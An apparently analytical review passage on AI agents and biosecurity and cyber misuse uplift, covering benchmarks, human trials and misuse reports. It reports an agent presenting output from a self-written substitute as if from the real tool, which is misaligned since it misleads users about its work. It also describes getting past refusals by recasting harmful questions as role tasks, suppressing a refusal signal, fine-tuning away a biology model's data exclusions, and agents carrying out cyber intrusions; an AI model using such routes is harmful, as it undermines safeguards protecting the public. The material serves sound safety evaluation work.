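|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.01 | 7% |
| With a role prompt | 1.70 | 16% |
| With a role prompt and web access | 1.99 | 19% |
| With a role prompt, web access and long examples | 1.96 | 23% |
| Complete WebThinker agent | 2.31 | 42% |

A role prompt tells the model what part it plays in a research project. Without web access or further steps, this prompt produced 73% of the total rise in the detail score. It presumably gave the model no new facts about the harmful topics, so the extra detail must have come from what the model had learned in training. The judge still classified most of these answers as refusals, which again shows that its verdict and the detail score are only loosely related.

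Web access raised the score by 0.29 when the model had only a role prompt, and it mattered more in the complete agent. Removing retrieval from WebThinker lowered the score by 0.60, from 2.31 to 1.71, while judged compliance stayed about the same. This is the paper's best evidence that web access makes the content richer, separately from any effect on compliance.

The first row may mix two measures. It gives judged compliance for the model alone as 7%, but the main results give 0%, and 7% is the model's keyword figure. A mix-up would make the change from the first row to the second look too large or too small, but would not affect the comparisons among the later rows.

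On SciSafeEval, a set of 789 medical queries, whether the agent appears to add willingness, detail or both depends on the measure. When WebThinker-32B ran as an agent rather than alone, its detail score rose from 0.10 to 2.51 and its judged compliance from 5% to 67%, but the share of its answers without a refusal phrase did not rise (41% alone, 38% as an agent). Since only 5% of the chat replies were judged compliant, most of those without a refusal phrase evidently gave no help. With Qwen2.5 7B, judged compliance hardly moved (3% to 4%), while the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 68% to 98% and the detail score from 0.05 to 1.49.

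Running helpful-only versions of the models with and without the agent would have separated the two. The researchers had a version of Qwen3-8B with its refusals removed, but used it only to write training examples for another part of the study.

### Roles, tasks and what the model detects

Chen and colleagues tested whether WebThinker's division of work into roles lowers refusals. They first added a role's name and description to each harmful question, then replaced the question with a task that someone in that role would carry out. The model alone failed to refuse 9.9% of the original questions.

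| Role | Role added to the question | Task for that role |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 13% | 51% |
| Research assistant | 13% | 59% |
| Web explorer | 15% | 58% |
| Writing assistant | 22% | 76% |
| Article editor | 13% | 57% |

The paper attributes the rise to role assignment, but the role alone added only 3 to 12 percentage points, while changing the question into a task added another 38 to 54. An editor's task may contain much weaker signs of harm than the original question, and some tasks might be harmless on their own. Giving the model the same task with and without the role would show how much the role contributes.

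To look for the cause inside the model, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It distinguished refusals from other responses with 89% accuracy. Direct harmful questions mostly produced activity on the refusal side, and role-based tasks moved it to the other side. A second probe detected harmful content with 91% accuracy. During an agent's run, its readings were roughly neutral while the model explored the web and varied around the boundary between harmless and harmful while the model acted as research assistant. When the model wrote the report, the probe consistently detected harm, but the model still didn't refuse.

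This last result matters for safeguards because it suggests that the model had information about the harm internally but still didn't refuse. The evidence about cause is weaker. When the researchers suppressed the refusal signal without changing the prompt, judged compliance rose from 8% to 32%. This shows that the signal influences refusals, but not that roles work by weakening it.

The harmfulness probe also served as a monitor, checking the output of each stage, and the program stopped the run after six flags. Judged compliance fell from 42% to 5% on the StrongREJECT requests and from 35% to 4% on JailbreakBench. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a strict rule may also stop harmless work. Without a false-alarm rate for long harmless runs, a developer can't tell whether the monitor would be usable in a product.

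### Biology tests with browsing on and off

Developers can avoid much of the trouble refusals cause by testing helpful-only models or asking questions that models don't refuse. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* (February 2025) reports several biology tests of the same research model with and without browsing.

| Test | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 27% | 28% |
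| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 68% | 72% |
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 87% | 90% |

The two settings differed by 2 points on another protocol test. Refusals can't explain much of this, at least on the multiple-choice questions, because the versions before and after safety training both scored 90% on those with browsing.

Safety training made a much larger difference on a set of questions asking for sensitive information about creating a biological threat. Without browsing, the version from before this training scored above 20% at each of five stages. The deployed version reliably refused and scored 0% on the physical steps.

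Web research could still be useful in biology despite the small gains from browsing. Multiple-choice questions rarely require an agent to gather facts from several papers, and practical laboratory knowledge may not be online. In July 2025, SecureBio tested these possibilities in its assessment of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI published in the agent's system card. SecureBio found that a helpful-only version was roughly as good as the earlier model o3 on tasks that didn't depend on combining sources. The agent also failed on 15 difficult virology questions that o3 usually got wrong.

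The agent did better on ten questions from World-Class Biology, a test of rare expert knowledge. SecureBio had chosen these questions because they depended on thorough literature searches. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 over ten runs. With so few questions, a system no better than o3 would still get at least four right about 5% of the time, assuming a 15% chance of a correct answer on each. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually failed, which makes o3 look somewhat worse than it would on a fresh set. Still, the result fits the idea that agents help mainly with synthesis.

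The product also changed during testing. ChatGPT agent had been searching and running code for long periods, but on two other sets of questions it began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. Something else in the product may have changed at the same time, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows how easily a test of an agent can fail to measure its agentic behavior.

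Seven outside experts also each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only agent. They rated it close to a specialist on tasks such as retrieving and troubleshooting protocols, but weaker at tasks that required using software, partly because of technical faults. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for people with laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars, though each would lose just one mark on a graded question.

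By 2026, models scored much higher with or without an elaborate scaffold. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score on World-Class Biology as 68% inside OpenAI's Codex scaffold and about 68% without it. This is consistent with the 2025 result, which covered only questions chosen for their dependence on literature, because SecureBio used the whole test this time. The model beat every human specialist who had taken part in each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests.

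More computing may improve performance where a scaffold doesn't, although the evidence is indirect. In a June 2026 system card, OpenAI compared its biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs with roughly ten times the computing budget. GPT-5.5 Pro did better on the tests related to biological threats. But OpenAI had not specifically trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology or threat creation, so the larger budget may not account for the whole difference.

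### Agents against human experts

Short questions can't show whether an agent can finish a piece of work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three computer-based tasks: designing DNA fragments that fit together, getting a sequence past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, and programming a laboratory robot. Each model worked in an agent scaffold with programming tools, plus web search for two of the tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, and a program graded the results, giving partial credit.

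For comparison, the researchers recruited biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python experience. The biologists had up to five hours per task and could not use AI.

| System | Fragment design | Robot programming |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00, refused over half | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 1.00 |
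| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71, refused over half | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70, refused over half | 1.00 |
| Human experts, average | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The paper concludes that every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. This is true only of the scored attempts, which exclude refusals. On the screening task, three of the eight models refused every time and a fourth refused more than 90% of the time. The other four scored between 0.39 and 0.78, compared with 0.22 for the experts. The lowest-scoring of these four ranked at the 54th percentile of the experts.

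Excluding refusals is reasonable for measuring ability, but the resulting score doesn't show what a customer would get. Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on the fragment designs it attempted. If each refusal counted as zero, its average would be below 0.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely refused, would keep most of its 0.94.

The human scores probably understate what experts can do. Participants had to write code, although biologists would normally design fragments with specialist software or by hand, and several lost marks through programming errors. Only 9 to 13 experts' results counted for each task. Participants had to make a reasonable effort to be paid, but their pay didn't depend on their score. Liu and colleagues suggest letting experts use their usual tools and giving them early feedback. The experiment shows that agents outperformed qualified people at a coding version of these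 tasks, but it's much weaker evidence that they outperform a working laboratory.

The benchmark has no chat condition, so it can't show what the scaffold contributed. A model that wrote the robot's program in a single reply couldn't have run it and corrected mistakes. A separate trial with a real robot suggests that the chance to make corrections matters. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the programs, and a person passed back the exact error messages when a program failed to compile. The model generally corrected each mistake after one message, and all three experiments produced the intended DNA. It had done less well in simulation, possibly because it didn't always use the simulator to check its work. A process that makes the model check its work may help more than just giving it a tool for checking.

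Human trials don't yet fill this gap. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people carried out planning tasks, but these compared people who had Claude without safeguards to people who had only the internet. They did not compare an agent to a chatbot.

### Refusals that still contain help

Counting every refusal as zero can be misleading, because agents sometimes refuse and then do part of the task. SecureBio (2026) tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on ABC-Bench in April, with the developer's external filters turned off. The model partly or completely refused 23% of the attempts at the screening task, but it still typically submitted a partly correct answer.

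SecureBio found the same behaviour in a test of protein design. In one task, the model included a refusal in every run but still scored above zero on average. It often declined the original request, offered a safer alternative, and then researched that alternative on the web until its answer met many of the original criteria. In another task, it sometimes refused, then kept using the tools and occasionally finished the task.

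A chat reply can also contain a refusal followed by useful material, but an agent has more opportunities to continue after refusing. Testers who discard every run that contains a refusal will miss this help. Tur and colleagues avoided this problem by grading refusals and completed work separately. Help inside a refusal could also explain why GPT-5.4's chat replies in the study by Chen and colleagues scored fairly high on detail even though none were judged to comply.

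OpenAI's planned release version of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol refused the screening task. A helpful-only version set a record on the same task, using a known approach that SecureBio considered inconvenient for a malicious person to carry out. The refusal therefore blocked an ability the model had. In another test, run after OpenAI's limited release, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best systems refused more than 90%. It correctly answered 99% of the safe prompts.

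### Web access and repeated attempts in cybersecurity

OpenAI's 2025 research model appeared to gain much more from web access in cybersecurity than in biology. The cybersecurity tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a participant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable practice system to find a hidden piece of text. All of the challenges and many of their solutions had been public.

| Level of challenge | 12 attempts, browsing off | 12 attempts, browsing on | 1 attempt, browsing on | 1 attempt, browsing on, leaked answers excluded |
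|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| University | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

With 12 attempts, browsing raised the success rate on university-level challenges by 36 percentage points. But OpenAI found that the model had often found hints or complete answers online. After excluding those runs, it found no significant difference between single attempts with and without browsing. The comparison is imperfect because some challenges have more published solutions than others, so excluding those runs may have changed the mix of challenges. Still, the apparent gain came mainly from looking up answers. Looking up answers would be of little use against a new system, although finding published information about a known weakness does help.

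Allowing more attempts had a clearer effect than browsing. On professional challenges with browsing on, the success rate rose from 29.6% with one attempt to 70% with 12, counting a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. If every challenge had the same 29.6% chance of success, 12 independent attempts would solve about 98.5%, so the extra attempts must have helped a great deal with some challenges and hardly at all with others. Repeated attempts are especially useful in these challenges because finding the hidden text immediately confirms success. In a product, each extra attempt also gives the safeguards another chance to intervene. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but caused some problems for legitimate users.

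### Coding agents and specialist biology tools

Most of these tests treat an agent as a better-equipped chatbot. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 post by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, argued that coding agents also affect who can use another kind of AI. It appeared on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

One argument concerns biological AI models, which learn from data such as genomes and protein structures instead of ordinary text. The best-known, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins. Biosecurity researchers used to describe two separate risks. Chatbots could "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge, and biological models could "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design something more dangerous. A chatbot could explain how to use a biological model, but the user still had to install it, run it and fix errors. A coding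 agent can do much of that work, which makes biological models available to less skilled people and lets experts test many more designs.

Righetti and colleagues add that agents could help people remove safeguards from biological models or build new models. Some evidence suggests that agents are becoming capable of this kind of work. In 2025, ChatGPT agent failed to install a protein-design tool that SecureBio had asked it to use, so it wrote a substitute and presented the results as if they came from the real tool. A year later, SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that described them. Its versions achieved on average 82% of the originals' performance.

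Righetti and colleagues also ran a small case study. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes, had left out data on viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Earlier studies showed that further training could restore some of the missing ability. Lukosiute, who had worked as an AI engineer but had no background in biology, tried to repeat that result with the coding agent Claude Code. She finished in a weekend for about $760, and the agent neither refused nor asked about her purpose.

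The researchers measured the change by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. Median perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44 on the sequences used for training. On sequences the model had not seen, it fell from 3.60 to 3.09, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The improvement on the training sequences could partly reflect memorisation, so the unseen sequences are the better test of whether the model had regained a general ability. The run stopped before the model had finished improving, and longer training might have given a clearer result.

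The case study can't show how much time the agent saved. Black, an expert, needed several weeks for the original work, but Lukosiute could use code that other researchers had since published. She also knew how to run large training jobs, which most people don't. The study had no control group, and nobody tried the same task with a chatbot that could only give advice. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They consider the present risk from the modified model low, because other public models already do better on some tasks relevant to misuse.

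A broader objection is that a lack of data may limit harmful biological models more than a lack of programming skill does. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 with 2026 hardware. The protein data used to train it took decades to collect and cost about $12 billion. If a harmful ability requires data that nobody has collected, an agent won't supply that data by writing excellent code.

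The objection is weaker where the data already exist. Three graduate students built Boltz-1, an open model about as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months, and agents could shorten such projects further. Agents could also assemble new datasets from facts scattered across the appendices of published papers. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong constraint but expect its importance to vary between biological problems. They therefore recommend controlling access to new datasets on dangerous pathogens, screening DNA orders and vetting users of powerful biological models. They also want developers of coding agents to test for this kind of misuse, which may be hard for classifiers to distinguish from ordinary scientific programming.

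## What studies with human participants have found

A test of an agent on its own leaves out the person who has to ask for the right thing, notice mistakes and act on the result. Trials with human participants have found that AI helps people a great deal with biology questions on a computer but much less with laboratory work.

No public trial appears to have randomly assigned some people an agent and others a chatbot without tools. Existing trials compare people who have some form of AI with people who have only the internet, so they offer only indirect evidence of what an agent adds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials conducted in a physical laboratory.

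| Trial | Participants | AI available | Time | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 as a chatbot, no web search or other tools | 5 hours | Written |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Number not given | Claude without safeguards | Up to 2 days | Written |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Several chat models and a deep research agent | Up to 13 hours per task | On a computer |
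| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | 8 people | A version of Claude | Not given | Laboratory |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1, with its deep research mode encouraged | About 3 days per attempt | Laboratory |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI | 39 sessions of 4 hours | Laboratory |

### Written plans and answers

In OpenAI's trial, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant, and people with GPT-4 worked no faster than people without it. OpenAI concluded that the model gave at most a mild uplift, but the trial had only about 25 people in each group, so it could have detected only a very large one. Participants also found sensitive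 material online more easily than OpenAI had expected, which may have reduced the benefit of using GPT-4.

By 2025, the gains on written work looked larger. Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than people with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic notes that a similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference, and attributes the change to better models. That is plausible, although removing Claude's safeguards may also have contributed.

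Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes later trials in which Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates its Opus and Mythos models. These biologists worked much faster than those with only the internet and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments, but every protocol contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage experts' unworkable ideas.

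### Novices on eight sets of tasks

The trial by Zhang and colleagues covered the widest range of tasks. The ten participants without science backgrounds, including graduates in English and film, answered questions from six test sets. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, usually did one longer task each, with or without AI. The chat models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and the agent was Gemini Deep Research.

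| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Overall, people with AI did better on seven of the eight task sets. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. People without AI were right about 5% of the time, so the calculation is

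$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4.16 \approx 0.22 \qquad \frac{0.22}{1 + 0.22} \approx 18\%$$

which agrees with the paper's figure of "over 17%". Accuracy therefore rose about three and a half times, which is still a large gain. It also means that novices with AI got more than four out of five answers wrong.

The exception was the long virology task. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that not having to find it removed much of the models' advantage. If so, AI helps novices partly by finding the right document, which is also what a web-connected agent does best. This is weak evidence, because about 15 people did the task and their instructions accidentally left out a section.

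The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four test sets with expert scores. They scored 28% on virology troubleshooting, for example, while the experts scored 22%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had up to an hour and a half. The experts also worked without AI, so the result can't show that a novice with a model is as good as an expert with one.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with access to AI gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. They used a language model to search participants' notes about their work for complaints about refusals, so someone who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty. When the researchers ran four models alone on the long virology task, two refused most or all of the prompts.

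### Why people got less than the models could give

This table compares the novices' results with those of experts and of models working alone:

| Test | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 27.7% | 22.2% | 55–61% (newer models) |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best model) |
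| LAB-Bench, on practical biology research | 42.2% | Not given | 60.5% (best model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on expert knowledge | 27.8% | Not given | 21.1% (best model) |

The virology gap has attracted the most attention. Hindustan Times gives the score of 55–61% for the latest models, which is about twice what the novices managed. We can express the novices' result as a share of the gain that was available to them. With a model that scores 55%, the share is

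$$\frac{27.7 - 5.1}{55 - 5.1} \approx 45\%$$

and with a model that scores 61%, it is about 40%. This calculation is unfair to the novices, because they had models from mid-2025, which would probably have scored lower. The comparisons with the best model are also somewhat unfair, since a novice with several chatbots has no way of knowing which one will turn out best. On the human pathogens test, where the comparison is with the average model, the gap disappears.

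People clearly beat the models only on Humanity's Last Exam, and the evidence for that result is weak. The novices' score of 27.8% matches 5 correct answers out of 18, and the researchers cut this test short because of the leaked questions.

The notes suggest why people didn't match the models. About 81% of participants with AI asked a model for a direct answer at least once, but 83% also tried to verify the answers, and about half were unsure which of several conflicting models to believe. A novice who checks a correct answer and misunderstands the source may replace it with a wrong one. In this trial, people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but deferring helps only where the model is more reliable than the person's own judgment. Participants were poor judges of this. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time.

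An agent could close part of the gap. It can take on a whole task, so the user doesn't need to know which question to ask next, and it can compare sources that would confuse a novice. But on the shorter tests, the models that outscored people answered from a single prompt rather than acting as agents. A novice could have got much the same result by pasting the question into a chatbot and submitting the reply. Most of the gap on these questions comes from how people use AI, so closing it doesn't require a more elaborate scaffold. An agent should matter more on long tasks that no single prompt can cover.

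The trial included an agent, which participants used in 37.5% of the tasks they did with AI. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate results for those tasks. Even if they did, comparing them with the other AI tasks could mislead, because people may have saved their hourly request to the agent for the questions they found hardest.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers divided them into groups. Participants then worked on five tasks without protocols or technical instruction: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless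 virus and measuring RNA.

The main outcome was completing the three middle tasks, which model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is compatible with AI reducing success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

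AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In that task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. This comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who missed more sessions.

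Because there were so few successes, the researchers later fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any positive effect. The estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, even though the people with AI did slightly worse there, because the model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so good results on one task raise the estimates for the others. If AI helps people grow cells but misleads them when they assemble DNA, that assumption would hide the difference.

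The researchers also tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and for 21 of them, the completion rate was higher among people with AI than among those without it. These results aren't independent, because someone who fails an early step can't complete the later ones. But they do suggest that AI helped people start the tasks and get further through them, even if it rarely helped them finish.

### Two smaller laboratory trials

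Romero-Severson and colleagues came closest to testing an agent in a laboratory, because they encouraged five of their ten participants to use ChatGPT's deep research mode. The other five had only the internet. On the first attempt at producing an insulin precursor, three people with AI and one without it completed the whole task. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of AI about 26% of the time.

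The paper reports that, after a second attempt, four out of five people had succeeded with AI and three out of five without it. But its account of the individual attempts describes only two people in the internet group succeeding, one on each attempt. Help from staff also contributed to the totals.

The observations may be more useful than the totals. Deep research mode seemed to stop the chatbot from describing buttons that the laboratory equipment didn't have, but participants complained that its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the experiment. A long report is useful for planning but a nuisance during an experiment, so an agent's extra material may not help at the bench.

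Anthropic's 2024 pilot, with eight people and fairly basic protocols, found no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which left little room for AI to improve the results.

### Why laboratory gains are smaller

The most obvious reason that laboratory results differ from written ones is that laboratory work takes hands-on skill. A novice has to keep cells free of contamination and recognise by eye whether they are healthy, and text teaches both poorly. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. About 40% of the group with AI access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

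But this explanation covers only part of the results. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. AI also appeared to help most with this task. The models did worse at assembling DNA, much of which is design work that people do before they touch any equipment. They often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

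Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might notice such a mistake, but a novice may find out only after days of work, and may then blame their own technique. This could be why people with AI came to think less of its help between the second and eighth weeks, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

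An agent might reduce design errors, because it can use software to check a sequence before anyone orders materials. The technically trained novices studied by Zhang and colleagues scored 78% on a computer-only DNA design task with models from the same period. The comparison isn't exact, because they could write and run programs and their task was different. Still, the result fits the evidence that agents do well when a program can test their work. Software checks can't help with a contaminated dish of cells.

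The trial could also have missed a real benefit. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. Their finding that heavier users of AI didn't do significantly better at growing cells has the same weakness. The estimate slightly favoured heavier use, but with a wide margin of error.

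Finally, the models are old. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last weeks of the trial, and the researchers warn that their results may not apply when developers add scaffolds and tools. Torres has said that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. His group planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026. Trials like this one have not yet tested current agents, so the laboratory evidence mainly covers novices using chatbots in mid-2025.

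### The sceptics' case and the replies to it

In their 2025 review, Peppin and colleagues concluded that research on AI and biological risk was immature and often speculative, and that the available studies did not show an immediate risk from the language models of the time. Their main criticisms were that some studies had no search-only comparison group and that many neglected the steps after gathering information.

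Later trials have largely answered the complaint about search engines. Anthropic's written trials and the one by Zhang and colleagues support the claim that AI gives people more than a search engine does, at least on written tasks. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the trial by Zhang and colleagues was independent. Replying to sceptics in general without naming the review, Anthropic also argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website can't help someone in real time when a procedure goes wrong.

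The argument that information isn't enough has held up better. The trial by Hong and colleagues met many of the sceptics' methodological demands. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, included an internet-only group and did not tell the people assessing samples which group had produced them. They found no significant improvement in finished laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that make these models, helped fund the trial, but the researchers say funders had no authority over its design.

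Anthropic's best reply is that practical knowledge that people rarely write down is not an almost complete barrier. If it were, novices with only the internet should have failed nearly everything in the laboratory, and they did not. This weakens one of the sceptics' reasons for reassurance, but it doesn't show that AI adds anything. Luca Righetti, another of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that people shouldn't dismiss the fact that some novices produced a virus at all. That doesn't show that AI helped either, because those who completed the core tasks were split almost evenly between the two groups.

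Part of the remaining disagreement is about who is likely to misuse AI. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, argues that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a British policy organisation, thinks that people with an advanced degree in biology may have a better chance of benefiting. Both can be right. The two largest recent trials recruited only novices, and Torres says there is still no good evidence on whether AI helps most when the user is an experienced laboratory scientist or unusually skilled at using AI. Skilled users who know how to set up and correct an agent may get much more from it than the average participant would.

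### Misuse that Anthropic detected

Companies also see how customers use their models outside trials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Business Standard summarises the five biological cases, all of which involved research that could have legitimate uses:

| Case | What Claude did | What happened |
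|---|---|---|
| Grant application for work to make a virus spread more easily | Nothing reported, as a classifier blocked the request | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| Planning of bird flu research | Data analysis, study design and writing, over several weeks and thousands of messages | Classifiers kept the researcher from more capable models |
| Grant application for work on poxviruses | Wrote the whole application in about an hour | The classifier did not block the request |
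| Study of venoms, mainly for medicines | Helped build a catalogue and a system for designing new variants | Anthropic banned the account |
| Computer-based redesign of toxins | Helped with several projects and progress reports | Anthropic banned the account |

In the bird flu case, Anthropic estimated that Claude gave only limited uplift and did no expert-level biology. The researcher had to use weaker models, and the work was still at an early planning stage. This estimate is the judgment of people who read the conversations. They had no similar researcher working without Claude for comparison, and they couldn't see what this researcher already knew, what other tools he or she used, or what happened in the laboratory afterwards.

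The poxvirus case has the same problem, because uplift depends on how long the applicants would have taken without Claude and how good their own grant application would have been. An hour is impressively fast for a grant application, and writing the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan in one go is closer to an agent's work than to a single chat reply, but an application is still far from a finished experiment.

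The number of cases can't measure uplift either. If Anthropic detects half of all such misuse, five cases would mean about ten attempts, and if it detects 1%, they would mean about 500. Neither total would show how much Claude helped. A better monitor would also find more cases even if misuse stayed the same. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical of misuse on its service.

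These users differed greatly from the participants in most trials. Several had links to state-supported research, and they appear to have been working scientists. WDBO reports that Anthropic considered its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company had been concerned that Opus 4 could help people with only a basic science background. A model can be useful to a novice and add little for an expert, so the five cases provide almost no evidence about the risk from novices.

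The same report gives a clearer view of agents in cyberattacks, because these actions take place on computers and leave records. In most of the operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. In one theft affecting more than 40 organisations, agents did nearly all of the work in about 34 hours. Such records show how much of the work the agents did, but to measure uplift, investigators would also need to know what the same attackers could have done with a chatbot or ordinary software.
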